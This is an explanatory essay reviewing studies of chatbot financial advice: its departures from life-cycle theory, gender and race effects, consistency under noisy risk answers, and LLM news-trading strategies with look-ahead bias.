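Simple rules account for some of the excess. Of the recommended saving rates, 31% were multiples of 10%, and 34% of the saving amounts were multiples of $5,000. In retirement, over 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, in line with a well-known rule of thumb among financial planners. Under the theory, almost nobody should withdraw so little. A retiree who sticks to 4% is unlikely to run out of money but quite likely to die with a lot of it unspent. That suits people who want to leave an inheritance, but respondents rarely mentioned wanting to.

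The advice after a job loss is harder to defend. Income in the simulation fell by about half, and the spending GPT-5.2 recommended fell by a similar percentage. Under the theory, spending should barely change, because people should draw on their savings. GPT-5.2 had recommended building an emergency fund in earlier years, but it mostly failed to recommend using the fund after the job loss.

GPT-5.2 also let portfolios drift. The investor from earlier has $12,000 of their $20,000 in shares. If shares rise by 20%, that proportion goes from 60% to 64%, and to rebalance, or return to 60%, the investor would have to sell about $960 of shares. GPT-5.2 tended to say where new savings should go and to leave existing holdings alone, so the proportion in shares moved almost one for one with the market. Earlier research on real households found about half as much inertia. A few points of drift matter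 very little in any one year, but over decades of rising markets they can leave someone with far more in shares than they chose.

### Better prompts and newer models

Some of these faults come from the prompts. The researchers also tried their own structured prompt, in which they listed the person's full finances, stated what to assume about returns and taxes, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in life cycle planning. With this prompt, the advice relied less on round numbers and included higher spending for retirees and smaller spending cuts after a job loss, but portfolios drifted as much as before.

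Changing the model made less difference than changing the prompt:

| Model | Prompt | Implied discount factor | Implied risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Respondents' own | 1.034 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Structured | 0.990 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Respondents' own | 1.054 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Respondents' own | 1.032 | 5.3 |

Like GPT-5.2, both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, a more recent OpenAI model, tended to recommend round numbers, gave poor advice after job loss and failed to rebalance. It's a little discouraging that a newer model didn't fix these faults, since few investors could write the structured prompt. Those who know to ask for life cycle planning and can list the relevant assumptions about returns need the advice less than most.

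The test was also somewhat unfair to the models. GPT-5.2 had to answer within 200 words, without asking questions, and at low reasoning effort, which the researchers chose to imitate the default ChatGPT experience. When they sent the same prompt five times, the recommended equity share had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. Only a small part of that variation came from GPT-5 Mini's conversion of the advice into numbers.

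### Different groups, different advice

To compare the advice that different groups get, the researchers reran the simulation with prompts from one group of respondents at a time. Pay, job losses and market returns stayed the same, so any difference in wealth came from the prompts and the answers to them.

| Whose prompts | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong | People who got all five right | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Equity share 1.6 points lower |
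| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Less saving |
| Women | Men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Equity share 2.9 points lower |

Advice that leads to lower wealth is not always worse advice. If women wrote more cautious prompts because they wanted less risk, part of the wealth gap reflects advice that suited their preferences.

Choukhmane and colleagues separated the effect of what people write from the effect of their stated gender. They randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the start of the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. In that year's advice, the diversified equity share was 1.50 points lower for women's prompts labelled "I am a woman" than for men's prompts labelled "I am a man". About two-thirds of this gap, 0.96 points, came from the content of the prompts. Men wrote more about stocks and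 investment strategies, and women more about debt and safe options such as certificates of deposit (fixed-term savings). The remaining 0.54 points came from the label alone.

The two-thirds split applies to a single year's advice, so it can't be applied directly to the $60,000. The experiment also tests only explicitly stated gender, whereas a real chatbot may infer gender from a prompt or have it stored from an earlier conversation.

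A half-point gap is tiny compared with the ten-point error in equity share that, by the earlier calculation, did little harm. But it is hard to justify, because only the person's gender had changed. The model may be using gender as a rough signal of risk tolerance or repeating stereotypes from its training text, and in either case the user doesn't learn that gender affected the recommendation.

For individual shares, crypto and similar assets, the gender gap came entirely from what people wrote. Labels for race had no detectable effect, but prompts by Black respondents led models to recommend putting 0.66 percentage points more of the portfolio into diversified equity than prompts by white respondents did. Prompts by Asian respondents led them to recommend 0.65 points less than prompts by white respondents. The researchers warn that developers may have trained models to ignore an explicit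 statement like "I am Black" without removing their reactions to subtler signs such as names or dialect.

Other studies disagree about gender bias. Fieberg and colleagues found no evidence of discrimination across their 32 models. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), cited by Choukhmane and colleagues, found that 33 models recommended equity shares that were on average 1.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Some study designs could easily miss an effect this small, so the most likely explanation is a small bias that varies between models.

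### Concentrated and fashionable holdings

The models' advice appears much less cautious in *Biased echoes*, a 2025 study by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, than in the studies discussed so far. The researchers told ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini that they had $10,000 to invest, and asked for a table of products with names, ticker symbols and amounts. They varied the investor's age (15, 30 or 50) and willingness to take risks, and ran each combination ten times on each model, which produced 270 portfolios. They compared these with a Vanguard index fund that holds shares from around the world.

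| | Models' portfolios | World fund |
|---|---|---|
| US companies' part of the shares | Over 93% | 59% |
| Held in the three most heavily traded shares of the past three months | Up to 28% | 9% |
| Held in single shares or actively managed funds | Over 51% | 0% |

An actively managed fund pays someone to choose investments to try to beat the market, and usually costs more than an index fund. The models' portfolios also had higher fees and held more technology and consumer companies than the world fund.

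Over the 18 months to January 2025, the risk-adjusted returns of ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios were statistically no different from the world fund's, while Copilot's were worse. Technology shares did very well in that period, which probably made portfolios full of them look better than they were.

The researchers also tested, with ChatGPT only, whether users could fix the problem by changing the prompt. Adding "I don't want to pay any management fees" did little, and over 48% of the money still went to individual shares and active funds. A broader instruction to avoid common mistakes "such as lack of diversification, cluster risks, and active management" worked much better. The US portion fell to about 80%, and the amount in heavily traded shares was no longer distinguishable from the world fund's. Fees fell by a little over 0.06 percentage points, or about $6 a year on $10,000.

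Asking for socially responsible investments did not improve the portfolios' average rating for environmental and social conduct. The resulting portfolios also had more active management, higher fees, a heavy concentration in utilities and worse risk-adjusted returns than the world fund.

About 95% of the recommendations came with a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a financial adviser. Winder argues in *Be careful! Financial advice from AI comes with risks* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) that the confident, caring tone and the disclaimers create a "veneer of trust" that can hide risks.

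### Why the findings conflict

GPT-3.5 was a much weaker model than GPT-5.2, but that can't fully explain the difference in results. Winder and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found the same kinds of risk, with even more concentration in a few sectors and higher fees. Those two models are also old by now, so newer models may have improved.

The wording of the request probably matters more. Asking for a table of names and ticker symbols encourages a model to list stocks. In the survey by Choukhmane and colleagues, fewer than 3% of respondents named a specific ticker, and GPT-5.2 mostly answered with types of investment. Vanguard's products appeared in only 7% of its answers, and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin in about 2%.

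Asking for tickers isn't enough to produce stock-picking, though. The 2023 study of GPT-4 asked for them too, and in the one portfolio it shows in full, GPT-4 recommended only low-cost funds. But its prompt mentioned retirement and a typical financial adviser. The prompt in *Biased echoes* mentioned neither and, for a third of the portfolios, said the investor was "willing to take a lot of risks". Adding one sentence about common mistakes also changed the portfolios a lot, which suggests that the difference comes from the prompts.

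The two studies also measured different things. Choukhmane and colleagues compared the advice with respondents' actual finances and with life cycle theory. Their simulation has just one diversified share fund, with returns based on the US market, so a person who invests only in a fund of American shares counts as fully diversified, even though they would look badly concentrated compared with a world fund. GPT-5.2's advice could therefore have a home bias as strong as the one *Biased echoes* reports without the simulation detecting it.

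Some of the other risks follow from the American tilt. If the three most heavily traded shares were all American and made up 9% of a world fund that was 59% American, they would make up about 14% of an index-style portfolio that was 93% American. The figure for the worst model was 28%, so picking fashionable shares would have to explain the other half.

The world fund is an odd benchmark for cautious investors because it contains no bonds. When Copilot put over 46% of low-risk investors' money into government bond funds, Winder and colleagues counted this as greater sector concentration, although government bonds are a normal, sensible holding for someone who has asked for little risk.

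None of this explains the difference between the 51% in single shares and active funds and the 1% or so of GPT-5.2's recommended allocations that went to individual shares, crypto and similar assets. Some active funds may have counted as diversified in the simulation, but surely not enough to account for it. Newer models and more complete prompts probably both helped, but neither team ran the other's prompts, so it is unclear how much each contributed. An investor who wants a sensible portfolio should describe their whole situation and avoid asking for a list of hot products.

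### The model's own risk profile

When people asked for investment advice in the survey, only 40% said anything about how much risk they wanted, so the model has to assume a risk level for the rest.

In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) examined these assumptions by having three older models fill in a questionnaire that the US broker Charles Schwab gives to clients. They told each model to suppose it was an individual investor and repeated the questionnaire 100 times.

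GPT-4o had an average risk score of 24.7, which made it a "moderately aggressive" investor. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 20.0 and Llama 3.1 scored 19.7, which made both "moderate". Gemini gave the same answers every time, while GPT-4o's answers varied the most. Two people who don't state their risk tolerance could therefore get different portfolios because they use different chatbots.

A short description was enough to override the default. The models scored around 10 when told to be risk-averse and between 34 and 39 when told to be risk-seeking. Scores also fell with age and rose with wealth. Experience had a surprisingly strong effect, with GPT-4o's score falling from 24.7 with "some investing experience" to 9.6 with none. If models give advice in the same way, a 25-year-old could end up with very few shares because they are new to investing. Life cycle theory does not treat inexperience as a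 reason to avoid a broad share fund. But the models were imitating how a beginner might fill in a form, and they may advise beginners differently.

Choukhmane and colleagues cite a study by Fedyk and colleagues in which models' preferences between portfolios resembled those of younger people with high incomes. A portfolio based on these default preferences would suit a young professional better than a retired bus driver.

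### Compared with human advisers

In 2024 Hens and Nordlie compared the risk profiles that GPT-4 and Google's Bard, both now superseded, set for clients with those set by bank experts. They found no statistically significant difference for half of the client cases, and the differences in the other cases had little financial effect. The models were bad at explaining their choices.

*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared language models with a larger group of humans, 190 private-banking advisers in Western Europe. The advisers had each read descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients and recommended one of seven portfolios for each client, from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest). GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite then did the same. The advisers' average choice was 3.68. When the prompt gave no details about the adviser, GPT-4o averaged about 3.5 and Gemini about 2.5.

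The human advisers' own investments influenced their advice, so they were not a neutral standard. Advisers with more of their own savings in shares had real clients with more in shares, and they were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. The link between advisers' and real clients' portfolios was weaker among older and more experienced advisers. When a prompt described a particular adviser, including the adviser's own investments, Gemini's recommendations also leaned toward those investments, while GPT-4o's essentially did not.

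The final version of the study, published in July 2026, covers nine models. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports what the differences could be worth on £100,000 over 20 years:

| | Estimated value after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Average human recommendation, no fee | £230,700 |
| Average human recommendation, 1% yearly fee | £190,300 |
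| Most cautious AI set-up, no fee | £189,100 |

A typical adviser's fee removes almost all of the advantage, even over the most cautious model. If the fee were above 1.03% a year, the client would end up with more by following that model. Most of the other models were less cautious, so the client would end up with more by following them even at lower fees.

The claim that the models' caution did little to reduce risk is weaker. In the 2025 version, moving one step down the list of portfolios lowered the expected return by about 1 percentage point a year and hardly changed volatility over ten years. That result comes from the return forecasts the researchers used, not from the models' advice. With the figures used earlier for the equity share formula, moving 20% of the portfolio out of shares would lower the expected return by 1 point and volatility by 3.6 points, a trade many investors would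 accept.

Most of the models also adjusted less than the humans to differences between clients. Rumpf and colleagues, in a 2026 study that Choukhmane and colleagues cite, seem to have found the reverse, with models far more sensitive than human advisers to clients' risk preferences. Both results can be right, since models may respond strongly to a preference the client states and weakly to one they have to infer. The descriptions of the fictional private-banking clients gave their age, income and way of life, and the adviser or model had to judge from these how much risk they would accept. Similarly, GPT-4's advice in 2023 responded more to risk tolerance than to the number of years left to invest.

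King's College London reports that some newer models recommended more risk than the human advisers, and that one set-up of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the humans' choices. But a model could recommend each portfolio as often as the humans do and still give the risky ones to the wrong clients.

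## Does the same person get the same advice?

Consistency is easier to test than suitability, because an evaluator can show that advice is unreliable without knowing what the best advice would be.

The simplest test is to send the same prompt twice and see how much the advice varies by chance. An evaluator can also change a detail that should matter only a little, such as an answer that people often change for no good reason, or a detail that shouldn't matter at all, such as the client's race. The effect of either change has to be compared with the chance variation. If a chatbot recommends 60% in shares to a man and 50% to a woman, the gap means little until the evaluator knows how much its recommendations differ when the prompt is identical.

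### Repeating the question

When the prompt is complete, a model usually gives the same advice each time it is asked. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a study from Bond University in Australia, gave 1,000 invented investor profiles to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model received each profile five times and chose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in shares. Gemini made the same choice all five times for 92% of profiles, GPT 5.5 for 89% and Claude for 83%. No model switched between the 30% and 90% portfolios for the same profile.

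With only three portfolios on offer, small changes in advice don't show up. A model whose advice varies between 55% and 65% will pick the 60% portfolio every time. Vaguer prompts also make the advice vary more. For example, Choukhmane and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.5 points for prompts written by real people.

Switching chatbots changes the advice more than asking the same one again. All three models agreed on only 73% of the profiles. GPT 5.5 and Gemini each chose the 30% portfolio nearly half the time, while Claude chose it for 28% of profiles and chose the 60% portfolio more often. Claude also recommended more risk for a child's education money than for retirement savings, whereas the other two recommended much less risk for education than for retirement.

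### Reliance on stated risk tolerance

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested which of a client's details change the advice. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance, investment horizon and several other characteristics. They drew these details almost independently, so a rich client was no more likely to be old than a poor one. Four OpenAI models then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

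The researchers next trained a much simpler statistical model to predict the recommended allocations from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions. For the amount in shares, risk tolerance contributed more than everything else combined:

| Model | Risk tolerance's contribution | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
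| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

The simple model explained 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's equity shares. Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse", meaning that a decision that should depend on many facts depends on only one or two.

Web search didn't fix this problem. It made portfolios more diversified, but it also made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from one client to the next. Users also can't count on a model to search. The model the researchers checked never searched when search was merely available, and it searched for 0.7% of clients when they encouraged it to.

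Heavy reliance on risk tolerance can be reasonable, since risk aversion is the only detail about the client that matters in Merton's formula. The percentages also depend on the invented clients, whose risk tolerance was spread evenly from conservative to aggressive. If the clients had been more alike in risk tolerance, other details would have contributed more.

Ross and Lo have a better argument, which is that willingness to take risk differs from capacity to take it. Suitability standards require an adviser to consider both how much risk a client wants and how much they can bear, which depends on their resources, their time horizon and how soon they need cash. A client who ticks "aggressive" but needs the money for a house in two years is willing to take risks but has little capacity to do so. The argument that wages allow young people to hold more shares is also about capacity.

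Later models seem to do better here. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, risk tolerance and time horizon both strongly influenced all three models, while the client's goal, income and age had smaller effects. Because risk tolerance still matters so much, it is important to know how reliably people report it.

### Same household, different answer

People report their own risk tolerance quite unreliably. The US Survey of Consumer Finances interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009. Each time, respondents chose one of four statements about how much financial risk they were willing to take, ranging from "not willing to take any financial risks" to taking substantial risks for substantial returns. Among the 3,712 households where the same person answered twice, 41% chose a different statement the second time.

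In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used these answers to test seven models from five companies in October 2026. They selected 800 of the households, all with at least $5,000 in financial assets, and wrote two prompts for each. Both prompts gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets as they were in 2007. They differed only in the risk answer, which came from 2007 in one and 2009 in the other. The model had to reply with a single number, the percentage to hold in shares.

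The table shows how many percentage points the recommended equity share moved on average. For the repeat test, the researchers sent the prompts for the first 200 households twice.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice | Per step between statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
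| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 | 28.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 | 28.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 27.8 |

The first column is lower than the second because most households gave the same answer both times. The repeat test rules out chance as the main explanation. A developer who tested only whether the model repeats its answer to the same prompt would conclude that the advice is very stable.

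The sample prompt in the study describes a 46-year-old with $37,000 in financial assets who is willing to take average risks. At 28 percentage points per step in risk tolerance, choosing the next statement up or down would move about $10,000 of that into or out of shares.

The harm from inconsistent advice depends on how far each answer is from the best share for the investor. For someone with $20,000 and a risk aversion of 4, the earlier arithmetic implies that being 28 points off does about as much harm as a fee of $100 a year. If one answer is 14 points too high and the other 14 points too low, following either does only about $25 of harm a year. Bakshi and colleagues did not measure harm or claim to know the best share for anyone.

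The result was similar in other versions of the test. Telling the models to act in the client's best interest, writing the prompt in the client's own voice, and asking for a split between shares, bonds and cash each changed the average movement by no more than 2.5 points. The advice also moved by 11 to 18 points with data from a European study, which had asked people to rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, then asked again six months later. No crisis fell between those interviews, whereas the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two American ones and could have changed people's attitudes.

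The researchers described another 100 households eleven times each, once for every answer from 0 to 10. The models took age into account when clients were willing to take risks. At an answer of 10, they recommended about 85% in shares for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 and over. But at 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any of the 100 households. Ross and Lo's complaint therefore still applies to these newer models, most clearly for very cautious clients.

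Younger people get the least stable advice. It moved by 20 points on average for households under 40, compared with 10 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also adjusted the advice more for each changed answer. The advice also moved more for poorer households than for richer ones, mostly because poorer households were younger.

### How much should the advice move?

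The advice should change somewhat when an investor gives a different answer, because a different answer is some evidence of a different attitude. Bakshi and colleagues use classical test theory, a standard method for dealing with noisy measurements, to calculate how much it should change.

Suppose each answer is the person's true attitude plus noise from things like a bad mood or a misread statement. If attitudes stayed the same between the two interviews, the correlation between the answers is the share of their variance that comes from attitude. That correlation was 0.47, so 47% of the variance comes from attitude and 53% from noise.

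The other facts in the profile, such as age and wealth, predict 0.21 of the variance. Noise is unrelated to these facts, so all of the 0.21 must be attitude. That leaves 0.79 that the facts can't predict, made up of 0.26 attitude (0.47 − 0.21) and 0.53 noise. When a client's answer differs from what the facts would predict, the best estimate is that about a third of the difference is real:

weight = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

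For example, suppose the statements are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk). If a client's other facts predict a 2 and the client answers 3, the best estimate of their attitude is 2.33. A model that moves its advice by 28 points per step should move it by about 9 points for this client (28 × 0.33 ≈ 9).

This calculation assumes that 28 points is how the model would respond if it were given the client's true attitude. If the model already allows for noise in the answer, the correction discounts the answer twice. Bakshi and colleagues tested this by telling the models that answers to the question are very reliable. If the models had been discounting heavily, their advice should have become much more sensitive to the answer. The sensitivity of five models barely changed. Without the note, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly as it did with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 77% as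 strongly, so those two may discount a little, but far less than they should according to the theory. The test isn't conclusive, because a model could ignore the note and keep discounting.

The calculation also treats every change of answer as noise, although some people surely had good reasons to become more cautious between 2007 and 2009. If the answer is more reliable than 0.47, the advice should move more:

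| Assumed reliability | Weight | What a 28-point response should become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (two-year retest) | 0.33 | 9 points |
| 0.57 (six-month retest) | 0.46 | 13 points |
| 0.68 (average for measures of stated risk attitude in the European study) | 0.59 | 17 points |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 21 points |

The top row probably overstates the problem, and 13 to 17 points seems more realistic. Even at 0.80, which is higher than any retest result the researchers know of for a single risk question, six of the seven models moved their advice 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as they should have, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved its advice by about the right amount.

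Any adviser, human or chatbot, who relies heavily on one noisy answer has this problem, so this evidence doesn't show that chatbots are worse than people. But Rumpf and colleagues found that a model was about three times as sensitive to that answer as human advisers were, which suggests that the problem is smaller for people.

### Steadying the advice

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt warning the model that about four in ten people choose a different statement two years later. The warning reduced the average movement by 4 to 9 points for six of the models and by only 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. The models gave less weight to the client's answer and more to their age, which is roughly what Ross and Lo would want.

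But the warning also moved everyone's recommended allocation to shares toward the middle. Clients who said they were unwilling to take any financial risk were advised to hold 22% in shares on average, up from 4%. For the most adventurous clients, the recommended allocation fell by 6 to 8 percentage points.

Bakshi and colleagues also gave the models each person's answers to three more questions from the European study, about how likely they were to make particular investments. Each person's advice then varied less, but the advice also differed less between people, so for most models it did not clearly become more stable relative to those differences. The average equity share fell by 6 to 12 points. The questions were about specific products, such as a growth fund or government bonds, so a properly designed set of risk questions might work better. In theory, averaging three equally good versions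 of the original question would raise reliability from 0.47 to 0.73.

The most successful remedy was to ask the client. In this test, the models received a household's previous risk answer and a new one that was a step higher or lower. The adviser then asked which answer was right and whether any difference was deliberate, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one version the client replied that the new answer was a mistake, and in the other that it was a real change of mind. An ideal adviser would change the advice only after a real change of mind.

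| | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| Model advises at once | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| Model gets the warning about noise | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| Model sees the client's reply to the question | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The warning reduced both kinds of movement by about half because, unlike the client's reply, it doesn't help the model distinguish a mistake from a change of mind. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so an investor could get much of the benefit by stating their previous answer and explaining why it has changed.

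The replies in this test came from a script, though, and were unusually clear. The researchers also supplied the question, so the test doesn't show that a chatbot would ask it on its own. Real people may not know why their answer changed. Someone who feels bold after a good month in the market might sincerely confirm the bolder answer, and the model would then base its advice on that answer.

Discounting a client's answers at all is also open to objection, because how much risk to take is the client's choice. An adviser who hears "no risk" and recommends 22% in shares has overruled the client, unless the client misread the question, in which case the adviser has corrected a mistake. The adviser can't tell from one answer which of these happened. Bakshi and colleagues therefore favour gathering more information, such as by asking again or averaging a returning client's past answers. That seems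 right to me as a default for a chatbot, which can easily ask again.

### Changing only race, gender or caste

An investor's race or gender should not affect the advice once the model has the relevant financial facts. Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) asked seven chatbots about emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and a portfolio, then changed the race or gender of the person described. They used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity during one week in August 2025, according to Quartz (2026).

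The most striking difference came from DeepSeek, which recommended putting 75% in bonds for a household led by a Black man and 30% for otherwise identical households led by a white man or a white woman. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes the investor as a 30-year-old with $300,000 to invest and a low risk tolerance. The 75% allocation arguably suits that investor better, so the white households may have received the worse advice.

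ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek also recommended larger emergency funds when the scenarios involved women and African Americans. Chatterjee suggests that the models may associate minority men with longer job searches. Claude recommended $37,500 for everyone, while the lowest recommendation from any chatbot was $19,500. The two accounts conflict on retirement withdrawals. The University of Georgia reports that all seven chatbots recommended 4% a year for everyone, but Quartz reports that two recommended 5% for some groups.

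These results are weak evidence of bias, because no account of the study mentions repeating the identical prompt. A 45-point gap is much larger than the chance variation in the newer models discussed above, but free chatbots in 2025 may have varied more. With seven chatbots, three questions and several labels, a few large differences could also occur by chance.

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, ran a far larger test, but on only one model, GPT-4o, which is now old. The dataset contains 31,734 answers to invented Indian clients who differed in gender, caste, age, education, employment and place of residence. GPT-4o gave each client advice and also estimated their wealth, income and savings before and after following it. The prompts didn't state these amounts, so the figures are the model's guesses. They add up to the following totals, in thousands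 of rupees, for clients with no caste or district given:

| | Women | Men | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice, mean | 165 | 265 | 60% |
| Before advice, median | 25 | 27 | 8% |
| After advice, mean | 264 | 387 | 47% |
| After advice, median | 100 | 120 | 20% |

The medians are much closer than the means, so a minority of very large guesses accounts for most of the 60% gap. A gap in guessed wealth is also different from a gap in advice. Indian men own more than Indian women on average, and GPT-4o may have been reproducing that difference. Still, the median gap widened after the advice, which suggests that the model predicted men would benefit more from it.

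Caste also had an effect. India's official categories include three groups eligible for affirmative action (Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes) and a General category for everyone else. The average total after advice was about 114,000 rupees lower for Scheduled Caste clients than for General clients, 113,000 lower for Scheduled Tribes and 73,000 lower for Other Backward Classes. When the prompt didn't mention caste, GPT-4o's guesses were close to those for General clients.

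Mahajan also reports that naming the client's district cut the gender gap in total resources before advice from 60% to 2.5%, and takes this as a sign that the model relies on gender when it lacks information about place. That conclusion is doubtful because age could explain much of the drop. The clients with districts were all 25, while the others ranged from 18 to 70, and the gender gap was largest among the oldest clients.

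The wording of the advice is more relevant to investors than the guesses. A second model compared the answers for matching men and women, and its judgments matched a human check in 97% of 200 cases. Women more often got advice about saving, emergency funds, community support and working from home, while men more often got advice about investing, starting businesses and building long-term wealth. However, a simple keyword count showed little difference in topics, so the difference may be mostly in emphasis. Mahajan sent each prompt only once, so there is again no measure of how much answers to the same prompt would vary.

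Effects are much smaller in tests with tighter controls. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, found their 1.8-point gender gap using prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". The gap appeared across five companies and in both older and newer models. It shrank when the prompt included more information about the investor, but didn't disappear.

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* included the client's risk tolerance, horizon, goal and income in every prompt. Gender had no detectable effect on the advice from GPT 5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude Opus 4.7 recommended slightly riskier portfolios to women, the opposite of the usual pattern. Only Gemini's advice varied detectably with ethnicity. For one borderline client, the estimated chance of getting the 90% portfolio was 37% if he was white and 27% to 29% if he was Black, Hispanic or Asian. The study chose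 this client because differences would be easiest to see in his case. It could have missed small effects in the other models.

Leaving out a client's gender doesn't guarantee neutral advice. *Implicit bias in LLMs* (Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav, 2024) describes an early test of GPT-4 that mentioned only the client's profession. The model gave less risky advice to people in stereotypically female jobs. Choukhmane and colleagues traced part of the gender gap to what men and women write, and that part would remain if nobody stated their gender.

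Human advisers treat men and women differently too, in ways that cost women money. *Gender differences in financial advice* examined minutes from about 27,000 real advisory meetings and found that advisers recommended funds with higher fees to women, even after accounting for risk. Women also received rebates on upfront fees less often than men buying the same fund.

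## Chatbot stock picks and trading strategies

Most of the advice discussed so far aims for the market's return at low cost. Some investors want more and ask a chatbot to pick shares that will beat the market. This is much harder, because other investors read the same news and have usually moved the price already.

### How a news strategy works

In most trading strategies built on language models, the model reads news or company filings and scores each company. The investor buys shares in the companies with high scores and sells short those with low scores. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. Because the amounts bought and sold short are about equal, the effects of moves in the whole market mostly cancel out, and the return depends mainly on how good the scores are.

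The best-known test, now mainly of historical interest, is *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023). Lopez-Lira and Tang gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024 and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. They scored the answers 1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for uncertain. For overnight news, their trading strategy bought or shorted the shares when the market opened and closed the position at the end of the day.

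GPT-4 correctly classified some headlines that simpler tools misclassified. In December 2023, the insurer Cigna gave up its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and announced a big share buyback. A commercial sentiment tool rated this news as good for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover premium.

Most of the price movement happened before anyone could trade on the headline. After overnight news, the companies GPT-4 favoured opened 1.27% higher on average, and the others opened 1.79% lower. Prices then drifted a little further in the same direction, which earned the strategy an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

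### What trading costs leave

An investor who holds one dollar of shares and has sold another dollar's worth short needs four one-dollar trades a day to replace both positions completely: selling yesterday's purchases, buying today's, buying back the shares shorted yesterday and shorting today's.

| Cost per trade | Cost of four trades | Left from 34 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 basis points | 20 | 14 |
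| 10 basis points | 40 | −6 |

With trading costs of 5 basis points per trade, the strategy would still have more than doubled the investor's money over the 32 months, but at 10 basis points it would have lost money. Lopez-Lira and Tang think only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the pattern.

The profits were also largest among the smallest companies, whose shares tend to be the most expensive to trade. For these companies, a switch from a bad score to a good one raised the next day's return by about 98 basis points, compared with 17 for the rest. Large companies' prices didn't drift after bad news.

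The strategy also got worse over time. Before costs, its Sharpe ratio (average return above cash divided by volatility) fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. For comparison, shares that beat cash by 5 percentage points a year with a volatility of 18% have a ratio of 0.28. Over the whole period, costs of 5 basis points per trade cut the ratio by about 1.7, so by 2024 even an investor who traded that cheaply would probably have lost money.

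The researchers suggest that more investors were using language models by then, so prices adjusted to news sooner. That's plausible, but market conditions changed too, and the study can't separate the two effects.

### When the model has read the answers

Lopez-Lira and Tang used only headlines published after GPT-4's training text ended, which guards against look-ahead bias. If a model's training text runs to 2025 and researchers test it on news from 2020, its predictions may draw on text about what happened next. Studies that don't take this precaution can report impressive results that are poor evidence of forecasting ability.

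Kodak's shares are an extreme example. In July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its share price rose as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 only Kodak's name, ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model assigned a 99.99% probability to "up".

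To turn this into a general test, the researchers asked the same question about many companies and dates, with "unknown" as a third possible answer. They treated the combined probability of "up" and "down" as a measure of recall. That probability averaged about 0.88 for headlines from 2020. For 2024, after the model's training text ended, it stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 attempts.

Recall does harm only if it affects the forecasts, so they also tested whether the model's reading of headlines predicted returns better on the days it remembered. Each standard deviation of extra recall made the predictions about 32% stronger, and this advantage disappeared in 2024.

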